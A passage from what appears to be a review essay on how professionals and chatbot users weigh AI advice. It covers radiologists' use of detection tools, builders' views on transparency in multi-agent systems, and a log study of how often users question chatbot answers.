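The lung radiologists understood their tool no better than the others did, but they investigated its results. When it circled an unexpected spot, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices and looked for the same spot on older scans. One radiologist who got three unexpected marks rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. Several valued the tool because it had sometimes found something they had missed.

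The breast radiologists spent less than three minutes on an average case, and years of unhelpful marks had convinced them that the tool wasn't worth more of their time. They also gave little weight to an absence of marks, because if an area worried them, they couldn't justify skipping a biopsy just because the tool hadn't marked it. In the bone-age department, a radiologist estimated 8 or 9 years, but the tool gave nearly 10, so the radiologist went back to find out why. The only evidence was the same X-ray and textbook, so the radiologist learned nothing new and kept the original estimate.

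This suggests that people can use advice sensibly without understanding the aid, as long as they can check its recommendations another way. Sources seem to have helped for the same reason in Kim and colleagues' experiment with language models. However, the three departments differed in their tools, diseases, images and time pressure, so the study can't show which difference mattered most. The hospital could have learned more about the display by giving some bone-age radiologists the highlighted X-rays and others the plain result.

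Lebovitz and colleagues also lacked full information on what later happened to the patients. The lung radiologists felt more certain after investigating the tool's results, but the study can't establish that their diagnoses improved, or that the breast radiologists were wrong to ignore their tool. It does show that the tools added work, which experiments with one short task can miss. The tools produced a result for every case, and radiologists in all three departments spent extra time on disagreements, even when the case was simple.

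Professionals may also use an aid because their employer or the law expects them to. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), an ethnography of an agency in Wisconsin, examines two algorithms that staff used under legislative and organisational pressure. Before assessing the tools, the researchers mapped the whole life of a case, including decisions made without an algorithm. Workers under such pressure may follow an algorithm's output without believing it, and a clearer display might change their opinion without changing what they do.

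### Builders on showing users more

People who design displays disagree about how much users should see. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company who had built multi-agent systems, in which several language models divide a task and exchange messages. Eight had technical jobs, five had roles such as product manager or designer, and all used such a system in their own work.

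To find a bug, a developer may need to read every message between the agents and know what information each agent had when it made a decision. One participant complained that the agents "talk a lot", which makes it hard to follow what is happening. Some builders therefore wanted to give users a short summary of what the system is for and how well it works. One thought it was too early to design transparency for users at all. Naik and colleagues warn that the detail developers need may overwhelm users, and that simplified displays may leave out information an auditor needs.

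The console of the *Royal Majesty* was a simplified display of this kind. It combined data from several instruments into one clear map but did not show that the position data were invalid. A good summary would have included that warning, even if it left out almost everything else.

The builders had ideas for a compromise. Two wanted each product to include a plain statement of what it can't do. Another wanted a log that lets people jump to the relevant part of the agents' conversation. One had shown users the model's confidence estimate for each reply, and had considered letting them hide replies with estimates below a level they chose.

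The "catch-22" in the title is about timing. One participant said that businesses need transparency to trust a system in the long term, but first want proof that it works, so transparency is not a priority when they adopt it. Another said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. By then, people may already have formed habits around the original display, as the ship's officers had.

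These are the opinions of a few builders at one company, and the researchers didn't test any of the proposed displays on users. The interviews help explain why products disclose the information they do, but they don't show which display would lead to better decisions.

### When users question an answer

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied what users do when no researcher has set them a task. They analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from about 98,000 conversations. The latest conversations are from October 2025, so they don't cover the newest models. In 368,644 pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these pairs, and carried on without visible objection in the rest.

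Most answers gave users little to inspect. About 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The 31.9% figure is probably too high, because about a third of the detected appeals checked in a small audit were false detections. The researchers estimate that appeals to authority were still 10 to 20 times as common as web addresses. Some sources may also have appeared on the user's screen but not in the saved records.

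The wording of an answer poorly predicted whether the user would question it. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the ratio of users who asked for support to users who accepted the answer was about 10% higher, and the ratio of users who disputed the answer to users who accepted it was 4% higher. The task and the stage of the conversation predicted users' responses slightly better. Among longer conversations, 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help were in the top tenth for user scepticism, compared with 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. This may be because people find out quickly when a technical fix doesn't work.

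Users also more often questioned answers that contained web addresses, but links don't necessarily make people suspicious. A user who is already sceptical may ask for a source, get a link in the next answer, and keep asking questions. The analysis accounted for the opening topic, the length of the answer and the model, but not for what the user had already requested.

A language model classified the users' messages. One person reviewed 200 messages from each sceptical category and agreed with about nine in ten of the labels, but nobody measured how many sceptical messages the model had missed. Users who seemed to accept an answer may have checked it elsewhere.

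The records don't show which answers were right, so the 28.7% rate, like an overall acceptance rate, can't show whether the answers users questioned were wrong. If 20% of the answers were wrong, users could have questioned all of those and about 11% of the right answers, or none of those and about 36% of the right answers.
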